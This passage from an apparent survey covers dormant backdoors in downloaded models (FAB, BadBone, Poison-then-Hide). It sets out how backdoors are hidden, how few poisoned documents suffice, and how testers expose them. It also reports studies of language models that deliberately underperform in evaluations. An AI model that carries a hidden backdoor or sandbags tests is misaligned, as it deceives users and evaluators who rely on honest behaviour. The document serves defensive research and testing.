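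By the time the backdoor stops working, less than a third of the suspect model is still in use, and Sharma and Trivedi don't report how much of its useful fine-tuning survives. The defender also needs a clean version of the same model, which for a dormant backdoor would have to predate the provider's changes. The downloaded model is easier to obtain, but it already contains the backdoor, so using its activations might only make the backdoor dormant again.

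Sharma and Trivedi also found that stitching can undo removal. They used three models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous biology. In one, stitching in the original model's activations at layer 6 restored accuracy on biology questions to its original level, even though two of the altered layers still ran afterwards. The original model may have supplied much of the missing knowledge. But the researchers recovered part of the lost accuracy using only information from the altered model, so some of the knowledge must have survived. Researchers who plant a backdoor and then remove it could run the same kind of test, which might reveal traces of the backdoor that the attack success rate misses.

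## Can a tester activate dormant behaviour on purpose?

A tester can activate some dormant behaviour by supplying the missing condition. The obvious way is to adapt a copy of the model that users can't access, then test it. Gloaguen and colleagues found that with FAB, their attack on language models, storing the weights less precisely or adding random noise to them brought out the planted advertising without any training. But none of these steps supplies a trigger, so a backdoor that needs both adaptation and a trigger could still pass the test.

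### Compressing the weights or adding noise

Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to the nearest value on a short list. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced. With 8 bits there are 256 values, and rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. With 4 bits there are 16, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.067, about 17 times as far. Real 4-bit formats use better-placed values, but they still distort a model much more than 8-bit formats do.

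Adding noise means shifting every weight by a small random amount. Gloaguen and colleagues measure the noise in each layer by its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. In a layer with 60 million weights, a norm of 2 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.00026 per weight.

They tried both treatments on the smallest Llama 3.2 model, using the version of FAB that needs no keyword. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned McDonald's.

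| Treatment | FAB | FAB prepared without noise | Variant that fine-tuning does not activate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 8 bits | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 bits | 91.8 | 55.5 | 0.9 |
| Noise, norm 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Noise, norm 1 | 11.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Noise, norm 2 | 99.1 | 94.5 | 2.5 |
| Noise, norm 3 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 19.4 |

Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect on FAB, but rounding to 4 bits raised the rate of advertising to 91.8%. Anyone who ran this model in 4 bits to save memory would notice the advertising. Noise also had a sudden effect between norms of 1 and 2, so a tester should try several strengths.

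Noise with a norm of 2 activated the FAB variant prepared without noise almost as well as the one prepared with it. Gloaguen and colleagues' use of noise when preparing FAB might have made it unusually easy to activate with noise, but that can't be the whole explanation.

The evidence comes from one small model with one planted behaviour, and Gloaguen and colleagues report no results for a clean model given the same treatments. The missing comparison matters little for advertising, since clean models almost never mention McDonald's. Unlike a tester, the researchers knew which word to count, but a tester would be unlikely to overlook the same brand name in nine out of ten answers.

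### Why noise can stand in for training

The user's fine-tuning changes the released weights θ to θ + Δ, and random noise changes them to θ + ε. In a model with a billion weights, the cosine between Δ and ε is typically about 0.00003, so noise does not even roughly reproduce the fine-tuning.

A more likely explanation is that dormancy is fragile. The provider has adjusted the weights to keep the behaviour hidden, and many changes to them disrupt that adjustment if they are large enough. In the version of the toy score with a counterweight, the released model already contains a complete backdoor, and noise could expose it by damaging the counterweight. Noise might do nothing in the version where the trigger has no effect until adaptation, because that version has no counterweight.

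The FAB results fit this explanation. Noise activated the advertising in up to 99.1% of answers, about twice the best rate from fine-tuning the same model, and the tester didn't have to guess what the user's data would be. But noise also activated advertising in the variant that fine-tuning never activated. A positive result therefore shows that the model contains something unwanted, but not how often the user's own training would activate it.

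Noise has also exposed abilities that language models were hiding. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. Some of them answered well only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers added noise at 101 strengths from zero upwards, repeated this five times, and compared the best score m with the score b without noise:

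φ = m / b

For a Mistral model that underperformed on hazardous subjects unless given a password, φ was 3.12 without the password and 1.01 with it. Across all the tests, models that weren't underperforming had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14. Ratios slightly above 1 are unsurprising, because the best of about 500 scores will often beat the original by luck.

The noise revealed the ability without the password, which is encouraging for anyone who lacks a trigger. But the researchers knew the right answers and could see the score rise, an advantage a backdoor tester doesn't have. The noise also only had to disrupt whatever was holding the model back, whereas to reveal a keyword backdoor it would also have to trigger the behaviour as the keyword does.

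In image models, carefully chosen noise applied to a network's neurons can sometimes produce the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) chooses the noise that causes the most errors on clean pictures. In backdoored ResNet18s, most of the misclassified pictures ended up in the attacker's target class, a much larger share than in a clean network. *BAN* (2024) uses a similar effect to detect backdoors. Both papers deal with backdoors that were already active, so a tester would most naturally try their methods on a model after trial adaptation. Nobody has reported doing this with a dormant backdoor.

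### When honest models fail the same test

Adding noise to a model's weights can also make a model with no backdoor misbehave, especially when the tester is looking for lost safety training. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) found that safety-trained chat models keep refusing harmful requests under small random changes to their weights, but lose their safety almost completely when the changes exceed a certain size. The models still write fluently at that point, so a tester can't dismiss the result as the output of a broken model.

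If a disturbed model helps with a cyberattack, that is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor unless a clean model, disturbed in the same way, still refuses. Testers learn more from the strength of disturbance at which each model fails than from a single pass or fail. A single random disturbance may also be unrepresentative. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which describes the same sharp boundary, averages its measure of a model's safety margin over 100 random directions.

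A tester can also make the opposite error, because a model that withstands moderate noise may still change its behaviour after training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites evidence that random changes to the weights can leave a model's safety intact, while fine-tuning moves the weights out of the safe region.

Noise is an even less natural substitute for prompt learning, which doesn't change the weights at all. A learned border or patch in the picture activates BadBone, and adding noise to the backbone may not have the same effect. No published test has tried it. The tester can quickly learn a prompt instead. When Yang and colleagues did this with a ResNet18 on a data-centre graphics processor, each pass through the training data took about 30 seconds, so a hundred passes would take less than an hour.

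### Trial adaptation

Gloaguen and colleagues report that FAB's advertising appears within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Their full runs lasted 2,000 steps. At their batch size, 300 steps use 9,600 examples. A user who already plans to fine-tune the model can therefore stop early, test it, and lose very little time.

The trial should use the data and settings planned for the real run, because FAB's activation depended heavily on both. A quick trial on a public dataset could miss a backdoor that the real run would activate.

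A tester also needs many answers to recognise weak activation. After LoRA training on mathematics, the FAB model mentioned McDonald's in 3.6% of its answers. At that rate, a hundred answers would have a 97% chance of including at least one mention, but a tester who saw only one would probably not find it suspicious. About 54 of 1,500 answers would mention the restaurant. A tester could easily see a difference of that size by counting words in the answers of the suspect model and a clean model adapted in the same way.

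Comparing the results with those from clean models is as important here as it is for noise. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five language models, some of which hid their abilities in tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that was hiding its abilities. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on tasks where the models weren't hiding their abilities didn't help, which is another reason to use the real task in a trial.

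A tester can also examine how the weights change during a trial, as Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, do with image models. They train a small LoRA adapter towards each class in turn. If a backdoor has already given class c a shortcut, that training should need only a small change, in much the same direction as the existing weights. For a weight matrix W and the adapter's change ΔW_c, they compute the size of the change and its alignment with W:

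E_c = ‖ΔW_c‖ / ‖W‖

C_c = ⟨W, ΔW_c⟩ / (‖W‖ · ‖ΔW_c‖)

They standardise alignment and change across the classes and rank the classes by z_C(c) − z_E(c), so the main suspect combines high alignment with a small change. They do this once with clean pictures and once with pictures generated from the model. In tests on 89 backdoored models, the two rankings agreed on a suspect 69.7% of the time, and that suspect was the target class in 98.4% of those cases. When the rankings disagreed, the method returned about two suspects, which included the target in 63.0% of those cases.

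The method needs no trigger, but all these backdoors were ordinary ones. It might work on a dormant backdoor before adaptation if the shortcut already exists in the weights. Otherwise the tester would have to adapt the model first and then run the method on it.

### A testing order

A tester can work through the four combinations of adaptation and trigger in the following order. Researchers have tested several steps separately, but not the whole sequence.

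| Step | What to test | Combination covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model as downloaded | Not adapted, without a trigger and with any suspected triggers |
| 2 | A trial copy, adapted as planned | Adapted, no trigger |
| 3 | The same copy, using trigger search | Adapted, trigger present |
| 4 | A clean model, adapted and tested in the same way | The same combinations, for comparison |
| 5 | The suspect model after every later change | All of them again |

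The first step can't rule out a dormant backdoor, but it takes little compute and sometimes reveals a warning sign. FAB's advertising model scored 51.6% on ARC, a set of science questions, while a clean version scored 59.0%. The version with the keyword "sudo" scored 59.8% on ARC, but it fell from 67.0% to 61.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, so running several benchmarks is better than running one. The 4-bit and noise tests also belong in this step because they need no training.

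The second step would reveal FAB's main form, but not the "sudo" version, which behaves normally without its keyword even after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues haven't tested that version with quantization or noise. Even if either could substitute for fine-tuning, the tester would still need the keyword.

Finding the trigger is the weakest step in the sequence. The backdoor is active in an adapted model, but a search can still miss it by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. It makes sense to run one search for small patches, as Neural Cleanse does, and another for faint patterns across the whole picture, as CLIP-Inspector does. For language models, the tester can compare the weights with those of clean models, using the method from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

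The clean models for that method can come from an unrelated task, but to compare behaviour, the tester needs a clean model adapted in the same way as the suspect, because harmless fine-tuning can also change how often a model refuses. Ideally the tester adapts several clean copies, to help tell whether a difference from the suspect is just normal variation between training runs.

A clean result applies only to the version the tester examined, because a routine update can activate a backdoor like the one Shin and Park designed. The same caution applies to a clean result after removal, because Jin and colleagues found that backdoors can rebound. A model is also worth retesting after it is quantized, merged with another model or given a new learned prompt.

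If the search finds no trigger, monitoring the model in use still offers some protection. The method in *Watch the Weights* (2025) learns the normal range of a similarity score from ordinary requests to a fine-tuned language model, then flags prompts outside that range. It caught 93% to 100% of backdoor uses the first time they appeared, with a false alarm rate below 1%. On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms daily, so the owner would need an inexpensive way to check them. The tests used backdoors that were already active, as a dormant backdoor is after adaptation.

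Yang and colleagues propose three further defences against BadBone, all of them untested. They name the ideas without describing a procedure:

- **Consistency checks across prompts.** A tester could learn several prompts for the same task and look for differences in behaviour. BadBone also worked with prompts of a different shape, though, so without the trigger the models might all look normal.
- **Separate tests of the prompt and the trigger.** BadBone is designed to do nothing visible when either is missing. Such tests would have to look for internal traces as well as wrong answers.
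- **Comparisons across tasks.** A tester could check whether a model's unusually high accuracy on one task disappears on others, although honest training could produce the same pattern.

### Knowing where a model came from

A BadBone attacker has to supply the model, so the risk is mainly in models from unverified sources, as Help Net Security points out. The outlet compares downloaded models to open-source software packages, whose origins many organisations already track. Models are harder to check than packages because their weights are difficult to inspect or trace.

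A record of a model's origin, or *provenance*, should include who trained it, which model they started from and what they changed. A digital signature can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. This protects against someone else replacing the file on the way, but not against an attack by the publisher.

Specialised versions of well-known models deserve particular care. Gloaguen and colleagues built a FAB model that scored 48% on Galician-language tests, compared with 42% for the standard model. A user who needed Galician would have a good reason to choose it, but couldn't tell from the score who made it. If the original developer's model is good enough, the user can adapt that one instead and avoid trusting an unknown intermediary.

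Provenance records also make the other tests more useful. A trusted copy of the same network provides the clean model for comparison, and saved copies of each version help an owner work out which change activated a backdoor. Shin and Park note that without such records, an attacker could plausibly escape suspicion even after someone noticed the bad behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues want users to report odd benchmark results and unexpected behaviour on the sites where they download models. Similar reports from several users of the same backbone would be a good reason to investigate it, even if each company alone might have dismissed a strange answer as a mistake.

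## Is a stealthier backdoor a weaker one?

A stealthier backdoor is not always weaker. In some experiments, making a backdoor dormant barely reduced its success after activation, and in one the better-hidden version was also stronger. But stealth can have drawbacks that a success rate doesn't measure. The released model may become less accurate, the backdoor may reach fewer users, and the preparation may take more computing time.

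### Success before and after adaptation

Gloaguen and colleagues measured the trade-off most directly, using the version of FAB that makes a model refuse harmless requests. They planted it in Phi-2, training five models at each of four levels of pressure to behave like a normal model before fine-tuning. The table shows the average share of harmless requests that the models refused.

| Pressure to look normal | Before fine-tuning | After programming tasks | After mathematics |
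|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 2.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% |
| Weak | 95.8% | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Moderate | 5.0% | 24.2% | 83.4% |
| Strong | 8.0% | 8.5% | 62.1% |
| Strongest | 10.0% | 3.3% | 22.5% |

Under weak pressure to hide the refusals, anyone who tried the released model would have noticed them. Moderate pressure hid nearly all of them, and the models refused slightly more often after fine-tuning than they had under weak pressure, so hiding the behaviour didn't make the attack less effective. Success fell only when the pressure increased further, from 83.4% to 22.5% after fine-tuning on mathematics. Stealth also got worse, as refusals before fine-tuning rose from 5.0% to 10.0%. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that too much pressure keeps the model from learning the dormant behaviour and leaves it with a slight tendency to refuse both before and after fine-tuning.

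The absolute numbers deserve some caution. In the main experiment, Phi-2 refused only 21.7% of requests after fine-tuning on mathematics, far below three of the four refusal rates here, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The backdoor in a FAB advertising model also became both harder to notice and more effective as the model was being prepared. An early snapshot mentioned McDonald's in 11.2% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 3.9% to 10.4% afterwards. A later snapshot mentioned it in 0.9% of answers before fine-tuning and in 15.2% to 54.9% afterwards.

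Li and colleagues found that making their backdoor dormant weakened it even less. They removed one part of their attack at a time and tested the result on Caltech101, a collection of object photos.

| Version of Dormant Backdoor | Success before fine-tuning | Success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.28% | 99.52% | 93.83% |
| No effort to hide the backdoor | 99.21% | 99.98% | 93.02% |
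| No effort to anticipate fine-tuning | 84.95% | 94.32% | 89.12% |
| No effort to keep the model accurate | 0.19% | 100.00% | 52.43% |

Hiding the backdoor reduced its success rate in the released model by almost 99 percentage points, but its success rate after fine-tuning by less than half a point. However, this was an easy test because the provider and the user probably had pictures from the same collection. Nearly every attack succeeded, so the test could have missed a weakening caused by hiding the backdoor. A task on which the unhidden backdoor worked only 60% of the time would be more informative.

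The version built without accounting for fine-tuning did worse in every column. Its backdoor was plainly visible in the released model, even though the researchers had tried to hide it. In this attack, at least, preparing for fine-tuning both made the backdoor work afterward and helped keep it dormant until then.

### The missing comparison in Poison-then-Hide

On aerial images, the Poison-then-Hide backdoor worked 99.51% of the time just after Jin and colleagues planted it, and 87.05% of the time in the finished attack. Between those measurements, the provider hid the backdoor and the user then retrained the whole network, so hiding may not account for all of the 12-point drop.

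| | Before the user's fine-tuning | After the user's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor not hidden | 99.51% | Not reported |
| Backdoor hidden | 0.01% | 87.05% |

The difference between the two figures in the last column would show how much hiding weakens the backdoor, but the figure for the unhidden backdoor is missing. If the unhidden backdoor also fell to 87% after fine-tuning, hiding made no difference, and if it stayed at 99.5%, hiding accounts for the whole drop. Fine-tuning alone could easily cause a 12-point drop, since in Li and colleagues' tests it cut a BadNets backdoor on Caltech101 from 91% to 4%.

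The closest available figure comes from the MARTINI test, which appears to have started from the unhidden model. After MARTINI and clean fine-tuning, the backdoor worked 81.50% of the time, compared with 87.05% for the hidden backdoor. MARTINI may have contributed to the lower rate, so the figure can't fill the gap in the table, but it gives no reason to think that hiding the backdoor weakened it.

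Jin and colleagues also varied the pressure to hide the backdoor in their experiment with house numbers. Success after fine-tuning was 59.21% at the default pressure, 52.35% with none, and between 57% and 61% at three other levels. Each figure seems to come from a single run, and similar experiments had confidence intervals of 2 to 5 points either way, so most of these differences may be due to chance. The results don't suggest that more pressure to hide the backdoor lowers success. Jin and colleagues don't report how visible the backdoor was at each level before fine-tuning, so their results can't establish whether there is a trade-off between stealth and success.

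### What happens to the model's usefulness

BadBone's success rate reached 100% on CIFAR-10 when Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 only to respond to the trigger, but accuracy on the user's task was 10.48%. A broken model that put every picture into the target class would score about the same, so the 100% doesn't mean the backdoor was stronger. The complete attack reached 97.64% with an accuracy of about 86%, so keeping the model useful lowered the success rate by at most 2.4 points.

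The attacker has to protect accuracy on two tasks, the original one and the user's. When Yang and colleagues did not try to protect the original task, ImageNet, accuracy on it fell to 5.78%, while accuracy on the user's task, CIFAR-10, was still 86.02%. A user who tested only the finished CIFAR-10 model would have found its accuracy acceptable. With both tasks protected, the backdoored ResNet18 still scored nearly four points below the clean one on ImageNet. The ResNet18 that Jin and colleagues released lost less accuracy on its original task, scoring 92.56% on CIFAR-10 compared with about 95% for the public model they started from.

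Some FAB models lost more. Gloaguen and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes the three-billion-parameter Llama chat model comply with harmful requests. The model's score on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, fell from 56.7% to 42.7%, or 23 fewer problems solved. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 68.5% to 56.4%, though its score on the science questions in ARC rose by almost seven points. The paper describes the models' performance as close to the originals' and highlights scores that are at least 85% of the clean model's, but these HumanEval and GSM8K scores are below that threshold.

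A tester has to make this comparison before fine-tuning, because benign fine-tuning can lower the model's score more than the attack did. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned a clean copy of the same model on programming tasks, its HumanEval score dropped to 34.8%.

It is harder to tell how much of the loss comes from stealth. An advertising model that wasn't designed to be dormant might lose just as many points, but Gloaguen and colleagues didn't build one. Their test with four levels of pressure gives a partial answer. On ARC, the Phi-2 models lost 7.1 points under moderate pressure, where the backdoor worked best, and only 0.7 under the strongest, where it worked worst. Scores on the other six benchmarks differed by less than three points between levels. Any trade-off here is between the backdoor's effectiveness and the model's accuracy, and has little to do with stealth.

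### Fewer users and more computing

An ordinary backdoor works on anyone who runs the downloaded model, but a dormant one can affect only people who adapt the model first. Even then, the attack may work only on users whose task and training resemble what the provider prepared for. Poison-then-Hide, for instance, stopped working when the user switched from photographed house numbers to handwritten digits. An attack with a 99% success rate on users who meet these conditions may therefore have a much lower rate across everyone who downloads the model, and no paper has estimated that overall rate.

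Anticipating the user's training also takes time. Gloaguen and colleagues varied how much of this work went into preparing FAB advertising models, then fine-tuned the models on three datasets.

| Preparation time | Average share of answers with advertising after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 8 minutes | 0.7% |
| 2 hours 19 minutes | 22.1% |
| 3 hours 32 minutes | 27.4% |
| 6 hours 4 minutes | 30.5% |

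The last two and a half hours added only three points on average, and the rate on medical questions fell slightly. BadBone took about 11.5 hours on an A100 graphics processor, and its success rate rose from 79.72% roughly halfway through to 97.64% at the end. Jin and colleagues needed 30 minutes to 6 hours per model on a single workstation card.

At this scale, the need for computing power hardly deters an attacker, because all of these attacks fit into a day on one processor. It matters more for large language models. Gloaguen and colleagues had to stop at about three billion parameters, so the computing power needed for a dormant backdoor in a model many times larger is unknown.

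### Traces in inputs, features and weights

Hiding a backdoor in one place can make it easier to find in another. Trigger size is the simplest example. BadBone's success rate rose as Yang and colleagues enlarged its trigger, a white square, but they note that a large trigger is easier to detect. The success rate levelled off quickly, from 97.64% with a square 10 pixels wide to about 98% with larger squares, up to 30 pixels wide.

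A faint trigger is harder to see but can be fragile. Jin and colleagues added random noise to aerial images before feeding them to models with an active Poison-then-Hide backdoor.

| Noise in the images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.50% | 93.88% |
| Slight | 88.62% | 91.78% |
| Moderate | 84.16% | 78.24% |
| Strong | 74.13% | 36.27% |
| Very strong | 50.80% | 4.00% |

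Under strong noise, the models still classified about three quarters of ordinary images correctly, but the trigger failed most of the time. The trigger's faintness is a reasonable guess at the cause, since noise of a given strength masks a weak pattern more easily than a strong one. But this isn't certain, because Jin and colleagues didn't run the same test with a visible patch.

Inside the network, a faint trigger may leave a larger trace than a visible one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, offer an explanation: an attack that changes the picture less needs to rely on more influential internal features to get the same result. The argument can be put as an inequality. Suppose the trigger changes the picture by an amount ‖δ‖ and has to raise the target class's lead by m. If C is the most that the lead can change per unit of change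 in the picture, then:

C ≥ m / ‖δ‖

By the inequality, halving the size of the trigger doubles the network's minimum sensitivity. CLP uses this kind of sensitivity to choose which channels to prune. But clean networks are often already very sensitive to small changes, which is why adversarial examples exist. A faint trigger therefore doesn't have to make a network unusually sensitive.

Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. Eight defences detect backdoored models or triggered inputs, and nine try to remove the backdoor by pruning or fine-tuning. The attacks were designed to hide in the input, in the internal features, or in both. WaNet and BppAttack, for example, have triggers that people can hardly see, but triggered pictures are clearly separate from clean ones in the network's internal features. Adap-Patch avoids that separation, but a person can see its patches.

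Xu and colleagues found that attacks hidden in inputs or features still depended on a few prominent neurons, and that defences which examine the weights could "easily mitigate" them. They blame the way researchers evaluate attacks, because designers usually test a new attack against the kind of defence it was built to resist and rarely against defences that work on the weights. The same criticism applies to some of the dormant attacks. Li and colleagues, for example, tested theirs against seven defences, but none was a pruning method.

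This pattern does not always hold. Xu and colleagues then built their own attack, Grond, to leave little trace in any of the three places. They report that it outperformed the other 12 attacks against all nine removal defences and resisted five methods for detecting backdoored models. The attacker has to control the whole training process, as a malicious provider does, and the results come from Grond's own designers. Still, the results suggest that the prominent neurons in earlier attacks reflected what their designers had paid attention to, and that a backdoor can work without such neurons.

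The comparison covers backdoors hidden in inputs and features, so it doesn't directly measure the traces that dormant backdoors leave. A dormant backdoor must leave some trace in the weights, though. If a released model had the same weights as a clean one, the same adaptation would turn both into the same model, and neither would have a backdoor. The trace may be small, or hard to recognise without a clean copy. CLP suppressed BadBone's backdoor using only the weights, which suggests that the trace in that case was fairly large.

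### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

A provider who controls training can use as much poisoned data as it likes. The amount matters a great deal to an attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data, because a few documents are easier to supply and harder to notice than many.

Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, for instance 0.1%. With D tokens of training text and documents of about 1,680 tokens each, that would take this many documents:

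n = 0.001 · D / 1,680

For a model trained on 12 billion tokens, n is about 7,000, compared with about 155,000 for one trained on 260 billion. If the assumption were right, larger models would be much harder to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor in both cases. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

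They counted a backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's answers by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If all documents were about the same length, someone who read 100,000 of them at random would have roughly a 15% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

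A simple counting model makes the result less surprising. Suppose the trigger never occurs in clean text, and the learner starts with a belief in ordinary text that is worth K examples. After n poisoned documents, its estimate of the probability that gibberish follows the trigger is:

n / (n + K)

The amount of clean text doesn't appear in the formula, because clean text contains no evidence about what follows the trigger. In real training, however, clean text can overwrite what a network has learned. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

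In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the data. In the first, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, a Llama chat model was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But these are simple behaviours, and 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the number of examples needed might not stay constant for subtler backdoors or much larger models. Also, none of the backdoors needed adaptation to become active.

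More poisoned data doesn't reliably make a stronger backdoor in the dormant image attacks. BadBone's success rate was 98.60% with 1,000 triggered pictures and 91.44% with 10,000, although Yang and colleagues increased the number of clean pictures at the same time. Poison-then-Hide reached 55.29% on house numbers with 150 poisoned pictures and 51.79% with 3,650. Limiting how much untrusted data enters training may therefore give less protection than expected, unless the limit is very low.

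The number of examples also doesn't determine how long a backdoor lasts. Souly and colleagues made three versions of the language-switching backdoor by mixing the poisoned and clean data differently. All three worked almost every time at first, but they weakened at different speeds during further training on clean text. One version weakened faster than another early on, yet worked more often than it by the end. Because they tested only three versions, Souly and colleagues decline to say what makes a backdoor last.

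## Can any inspection prove that a model is clean?

An inspection can prove that a model has no backdoor of a narrowly specified kind, such as one triggered by a patch of limited size. No efficient inspection can rule out backdoors in general, because some backdoored models are provably indistinguishable from clean ones under standard cryptographic assumptions. The proofs of this cover much simpler networks than the ones people download. Other theorems show that a user can sometimes recognise a trigger when it arrives, or cancel a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor.

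### When no test can tell the difference

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define undetectability for a client who pays a provider to train a classifier h that answers −1 or +1. A malicious provider delivers a different classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, the provider can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

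h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

The trigger can be a different small change for each input. In one example, a bank buys a loan classifier, and the provider secretly sells applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get approved.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on both kinds of classifier:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

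"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter n. "Negligible" means smaller than 1/n, 1/n² and every higher power of 1/n once n is large enough. If an efficient test certifies 95% of honest classifiers as clean, it must also certify about 95% of the backdoored ones. Used as a detector, such a test has practically equal true and false alarm rates at every threshold, and its AUC is 0.5.

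Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a provider can use any training method to produce a model with a backdoor that testers cannot detect if they can only send inputs and see outputs. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. A tester who also had the weights might see that the provider had added something, but still could not find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

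"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even to testers who can read every weight, but only for two training methods. Both produce networks with one hidden layer, whose weights are set at random and stay fixed during training. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption also used in post-quantum cryptography. The other assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few dimensions of noisy data.

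In both cases the provider tampers only with the random numbers, so the backdoor can exist even if the client chose the data and checked that the provider ran the right algorithm. A client could prevent this by supplying the random numbers and demanding a proof that the provider used them. That would protect clients who need the provider only for its computing power, but not those who also rely on its expertise.

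### Stronger proofs and larger networks

The 2022 proofs leave open the possibility that a tester with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for some deep networks. If the first layer compresses n input values into m, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No test can be more likely to flag a backdoored model than an honest one by more than this distance. When n is 10,000 times m, the limit is about one percentage point.

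The theorem applies when the first layer is random and frozen, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Unlike a backdoor with a typical trigger, this one lets the provider change an input a great deal while barely changing the output, which could make a system miss something it should detect.

An unlimited search could find pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but finding one would not be evidence of a planted backdoor, because honestly trained models have such pairs too. A provider who plants a backdoor has an advantage because they know a pair that no efficient search can find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 lattice-based backdoor gives no such advantage, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

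Neither set of proofs covers a typical downloaded model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 proof needs a known distribution of honest weights, and nobody has a formula for that distribution in trained networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of networks, but assumes that honest developers also obfuscate their models, or rewrite them to make their workings unreadable. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical.

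*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) addresses modern networks, but gives a formal proof only for an idealised setting. For real networks, it shows experimentally that existing defences that examine the weights failed, but a better defence could succeed.

The published dormant backdoors measurably fail to meet the formal definition of undetectability. An undetectable backdoor would leave accuracy practically unchanged, but BadBone and FAB both lowered some benchmark scores by several points. An undetectable backdoor must also evade every efficient test, and BadBone doesn't, because a tester could expose it by adapting a copy of the model and trying a white square as the trigger. In practice, though, a tester may not know which trigger to try or how well an honestly trained model would have scored.

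### Proofs for a limited kind of trigger

Some limits on detection don't depend on cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work universally without assumptions about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

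Even a specific question can be hard to answer exactly. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers a patch in a known position, with a finite list of permitted pixel values. The question is whether some patch makes a network choose class j for every possible picture:

∃ patch ∀ pictures: the network chooses j

For networks with ReLU units, a standard building block, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is therefore one of the hardest problems of this "there exists, for all" form, and at least as hard as any problem in NP. Even if each pixel can take only two values, there are about 10³⁰ possible 10 × 10 patches, and a patch qualifies only if it works on every picture. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so many real networks could be much easier to check.

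*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) narrows the problem to whether any trigger up to a given size can reach a given success rate. The method combines random sampling with guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs, and it verified most of the clean networks in its tests. If verification fails, the method searches for an actual trigger. Successful verification is evidence of safety, but only against triggers within the stated limits and for the weights the tester checked.

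### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

The 2022 theorems require a tester to judge a model before seeing a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the defender wait for an input and decide whether it is the trigger. They define a game for a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from F.
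2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that disagrees with f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and must say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the attacker knows the strategy.

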